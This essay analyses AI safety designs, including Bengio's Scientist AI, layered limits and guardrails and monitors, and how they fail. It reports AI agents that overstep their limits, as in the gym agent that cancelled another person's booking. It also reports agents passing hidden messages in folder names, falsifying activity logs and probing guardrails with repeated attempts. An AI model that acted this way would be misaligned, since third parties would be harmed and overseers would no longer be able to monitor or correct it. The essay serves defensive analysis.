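Developers of many of the leading general models of 2026 first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve them at tasks such as mathematics, programming and operating a computer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that models become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. The models companies have built fit this claim, but they can't show what would happen if a company relied on prediction alone.

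One defender of tools has compared the predictive part of a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 to a forklift. He says this part took 99.9 per cent of the computing power, and a light adapter made it useful for conversation. This supports the idea that learning from fixed data is the most efficient way to acquire general intelligence.

The balance has since shifted towards reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75 per cent as much computing power as its pretraining. It also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for its o3 model as for o1.

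Companies might spend more on reinforcement learning simply because customers want agents. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives more direct evidence on whether it is also efficient. The researchers trained language models of different sizes to estimate how best to divide a fixed computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent for one with 680 million. Pretraining on prediction still took most of the budget, but using it alone would have wasted some computing power. These models are tiny by current standards, so the figures may not hold for the largest ones.

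A forum commenter explains why this could matter for safety as well as cost. Training that is less agentic probably produces less agency per unit of computing power. But if it also produces less ability, a developer who needs a certain level of ability must use more computing power, which might bring back some of the agency.

Suppose, for illustration, that unintended agency grows in proportion to computing power, and that predictive training produces a tenth as much of it per unit as reinforcement learning does. A system trained by prediction will then have half as much unintended agency as an equally able one trained by reinforcement learning if it needs five times as much computing power, and twice as much if it needs twenty times the computing power.

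Nobody knows either ratio, and the assumption of proportional growth is disputed. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its estimates would get closer to the correct probabilities. The commenter's worry applies only if larger training runs are more likely to produce agents by accident, even when nothing in the training rewards agency.

How much more training prediction requires also depends on the task. A model can learn much of chemistry from text and published measurements, but it may need far more data to learn how to recover from its own mistakes in a long calculation if it never attempts one. Rewarding it for correct calculations would teach this more directly, without giving it access to anything outside the computer. But these rewards would also train it to pursue a result over many steps, the kind of training the Scientist AI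 is meant to avoid.

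## What limiting a pillar achieves if the pillars are coupled

Bengio and colleagues argue that removing one pillar is enough, but their Scientist AI limits both affordances and goal-directedness for redundancy. The second limit helps only if it holds when the first fails. If the pillars are coupled, one cause could defeat both limits, just as contaminated fuel can stop all of an airliner's engines.

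If the pillars are coupled, one cause could defeat both limits. The obvious candidate is intelligence, which neither of them restricts.

### How much a second limit adds

Suppose a limit on affordances and a limit on goals each fail in 10 per cent of systems. If the failures are unrelated, both limits fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of systems.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of systems turn out to be capable enough to defeat each limit 90 per cent of the time. For the overall failure rate to stay at 10 per cent, each limit must fail in about 5.8 per cent of the other systems. If the failures are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both limits fail is

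0.05 × 0.9² + 0.95 × 0.058² ≈ 0.044.

Both limits now fail together 4.4 per cent of the time, more than four times as often as when their failures were unrelated, although each limit tested alone still fails 10 per cent of the time. The very capable systems account for about 93 per cent of the double failures. Adding a third limit of the same kind would reduce the chance of total failure only to 3.7 per cent, whereas if failures were unrelated, a third limit would reduce it from 1 to 0.1 per cent. A designer therefore gains more from adding a limit that fails for a different reason than from adding one that the same ability can defeat.

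By this standard, the Scientist AI's two limits are a fairly good pair. One depends on the form of the output and the other on training, so a flaw in training would not by itself let the inference machine output anything except a probability. But the limits are connected through the people who use the system. A predictor with a hidden goal could give a high probability that letting it use the internet would be safe, and people who relied on its safety estimates might believe it.

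Having a second copy of the Scientist AI check the first one's answers adds less redundancy, because two copies with the same weights have the same blind spots. The copies would answer different questions, so they wouldn't always fail together, but if the first underestimates a danger, the second probably will too.

Even a limit that works may achieve less than it seems to. Some limits remove a danger, some only delay it until somebody learns to get around them, and others leave certain people to decide when to lift them. When a company releases an AI system, nobody may be able to tell which kind its limits are, because the system has not yet done any harm.

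### Limiting affordances

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced AI models for deception and similar behaviour, recommends limiting affordances because it thinks methods based on models' capabilities are not yet mature enough to support systematic governance. It advises controlling where people use a system, which tools they give it and what they permit it to do with those tools.

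Someone deploying a system would first decide whether the setting is high-stakes, such as a power grid, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. They would then ask whether the task requires each tool, consider everything the tool makes possible, and grant only the permissions the task needs, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege.

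A minor case from Australia shows why it is hard to apply. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount from news reports that a man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved its user up to third. He immediately told it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't.

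Nobody meant to give the agent power over other people's bookings, so a list of its intended permissions would not have revealed the danger. The user couldn't fix the gym's software. But a separate program that asked him to confirm every cancellation would probably have prevented the harm, even if nobody knew about the flaw.

Apollo Research doesn't expect such limits to be enough indefinitely. How long they last depends on two pressures. The first is that companies and governments will have growing economic and strategic reasons to give AI systems more tools and permissions, including in high-stakes settings. This pressure would exist even if no AI system sought more power. The second is the coupling between intelligence and affordances, since more advanced systems may exploit security flaws to expand their own access or manipulate poorly informed users into granting it.

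Unless people manage these pressures, Apollo Research thinks society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could cause a disaster on a national scale or worse. It advises governments and companies to avoid or delay this state. If society reaches it anyway, they should use testing, monitoring, control measures and emergency plans to try to prevent disaster indefinitely. Apollo Research calls this state inherently unstable and says each later change in a system's abilities or permissions brings another chance of disaster. A 2 per cent chance of disaster each year would add up to about 33 per cent over 20 years.

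On this account, limiting affordances is mostly a temporary measure. The main exception is a system whose task never requires more than a narrow output, such as one that reads medical scans and reports the probability of a tumour. Its owner has little reason to give it more tools, so the limit could last for as long as the product is used.

### Limiting goals

A guarantee about one component may not hold for the whole system, just as two household cleaners can each be safe alone but give off poisonous gas when mixed. If a scaffold supplies a harmful goal, an honest predictor's accurate answers help the combined system make better plans, so guaranteeing the predictor's honesty could make this combination more dangerous.

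Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that their safety bound covers only a single predictor. They leave other choices to the scaffold, which must make them by explicit, audited criteria. For example, if either of two forecasts would come true once announced, the scaffold may choose the one with the lower estimated risk of harm. The system then has a goal, but people can read it, which is a considerable advantage over a goal hidden in a network's weights.

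Auditing each choice separately is not enough, though, because small risks can accumulate. Suppose a harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each answer raises its log-odds by 0.01, too little for the guardrail to block the answer. If the effects simply add up, the probability after 500 answers will be about 1.5 per cent, nearly 150 times as high.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. If the budget were 0.1 and the system gave 500 answers, each could raise the log-odds by no more than 0.0002. But the budget works only if somebody tracks all the answers that contribute to the same harm. A user could evade this tracking by spreading questions over several accounts.

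The danger therefore depends largely on who controls the scaffold, even when the predictor and the guarantee about it stay the same. If a developer keeps the predictor on its own servers and sells only finished products, it writes the scaffold itself and can have outsiders audit it. If it sells direct access to the predictor, its customers write the scaffolds, though it can still refuse questions and close accounts. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the predictor without a guardrail. Removing goals from a model thus mostly moves the decision about goals to whoever writes the scaffold. A regulator that adopted Boddy and Joseph's proposed ceiling on agency would face the same problem if it measured agency only inside the model.

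Lu and Bengio make a similar point about assurance, the evidence that a system is safe. Assurance may be needed for a model, an agent built around it, or a larger system that contains the agent, and evidence about one level doesn't establish that the next is safe. They identify ten kinds of failure in the gym case and the security-test incidents of 2026, and attribute two mainly to the model, five to the surrounding system and three to both. A guarantee about the model would not have fixed the failures in the surrounding system, which include weak passwords and monitoring that detected trouble too late.

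*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* takes this approach to AI companies' own coding agents. It applies three established safety engineering methods to a hypothetical agent to look for risks that tests of the model alone may miss. It defines loss of control as losing the reliable ability to constrain, audit, reverse or stop AI's changes to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious loss. By that definition, a company could lose control through poor procedures even if its model had no harmful goals.

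### Limiting intelligence

A developer can keep an agent narrow by training it on data from a single field, or on examples that a general system without goals generates for that field. If the field includes no expertise in persuasion or hacking, Bengio and colleagues think people could have strong assurances that the system can't escape human control by itself, even if it is far better than any human at its speciality. A program that drives a car, for example, has goals and can do damage, but it lacks the skills to copy itself to another computer.

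This limit acts directly on the pillar that seems to cause the couplings. An agent that has never learned about computer networks is unlikely to find a flaw in one, however much it would gain from finding it. As long as the system stays narrow, the limit may remove the danger of the system escaping on its own.

A system's narrowness is harder to judge than this suggests. Bengio and colleagues point out that combining pieces of knowledge can give a general system skills that nobody trained it to have. The same could happen within one field, since a system that learns enough chemistry to design medicines will also know a good deal about poisons.

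Keeping a system narrow also limits its ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading AI systems are general partly because networks learn much better from many fields at once, which lets them reason by analogy. Narrow systems can still outperform general ones at particular tasks, but a company that wants one system for many tasks has a strong reason to reject the limit. If the training examples come from a general system, someone has to build that system first and keep it safe.

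The paper's main caveat is that narrow agents with complementary skills could collude. For example, an agent that negotiates contracts could talk an employee into revealing a password, and an agent that maintains software could then use it. Neither agent has the skills to do both. If greater access would help both agents reach their goals, they would have a reason to cooperate, even if nobody had programmed them to. A regulator who approved 100 narrow systems one at a time would not have examined any of the 4,950 pairs they could form.

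Collusion requires communication, which may be hard to prevent. Lu and Bengio report that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another in folder names. Collusion also requires goals that cooperation would serve, so a collection of narrow tools without goals wouldn't collude. Bengio and colleagues add that a narrow agent might find a way to create more capable versions of itself, so they consider a system with no agency safer. Limiting intelligence works best when affordances and goal-directedness are limited too.

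### Guardrails

A guardrail, unlike a wall, needs intelligence to limit what an agent can do. The one Bengio and colleagues propose has to consider every plausible interpretation of the safety rules and block any action that is too likely to violate the rules under at least one of those interpretations.

Suppose the rules forbid a building-management agent from disturbing residents, and it proposes turning off the water for an hour at night. A guardrail that applied only the most likely interpretation might allow this, on the assumption that residents would sleep through it. One that applied every plausible interpretation would probably block it, since some residents may be awake and need water.

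One critic of the Scientist AI objects that an agent more intelligent than the guardrail will probably be able to fool it about the purpose of the agent's actions. The objection matters most for preparatory steps. Renting a laboratory is harmless in itself, and whether it contributes to a disaster depends on what the agent plans to do there.

The 2025 paper partly addresses this by requiring the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. When an action is hard to judge, the guardrail would also use more computing time and generate explanations and test cases to improve its estimate. If the estimate remained uncertain, it would apply a stricter threshold. Bengio and colleagues still don't claim this guarantees safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. They think stronger guarantees would require restrictions on how developers build the agent, and suggest starting with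 an agent made from a Scientist AI.

This requirement means that, to maintain safety, developers have to make the guardrail more capable every time they make their agents more capable. If training a system only to predict takes more computing power than training an equally capable agent, the guardrail will cost more than the agent it checks, and companies will be tempted to let it fall behind.

Equal ability may not be enough either, because the agent can choose what to propose. If a guardrail has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that makes 100 dangerous attempts has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one past it. That chance falls to 1 per cent if the operators shut the agent down after the first block. How operators respond to a block can therefore matter more than a moderate improvement in the guardrail's accuracy.

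But shutting the agent down after every block is disruptive if most blocks are mistakes. If one proposed action in 10,000 is dangerous and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions, it will block about 100 harmless actions for every dangerous one proposed. After dozens of false alarms, operators may start letting the agent try again, or raise the threshold for blocking.

An agent might also deceive a more intelligent guardrail by controlling what the guardrail sees. At OpenAI, agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7 per cent of the agents examined had tested this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio propose a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel and reports to people by a separate route. The agent can't write to the monitor's storage and receives no signals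 from it, so it has fewer opportunities to tamper with the monitor or learn how to evade it.

They would combine the Scientist AI with this kind of monitoring, conventional software controls and independent checks, and they describe these safeguards as only "partially independent" of one another. This is the right sort of redundancy, because a program that allows connections only to approved addresses may stop an agent whose purpose the predictor has misjudged. A sufficiently capable agent might still defeat both, so their failures wouldn't be entirely independent.

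Blocking an action is also safe only if doing nothing is safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that their guardrail can safely withhold an answer, but they acknowledge that an agent needs a cautious default action instead. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour still needs steering after a guardrail rejects its next manoeuvre.

This kind of guardrail delays the danger for as long as it can keep up with the agents it checks. A developer could do better by never deploying an agent more capable than its guardrail, but other companies wouldn't have to do the same. The critic points out that a Scientist AI would do little about somebody who released a dangerous agent without any guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone can't solve this problem, and also call for legislation and international treaties.
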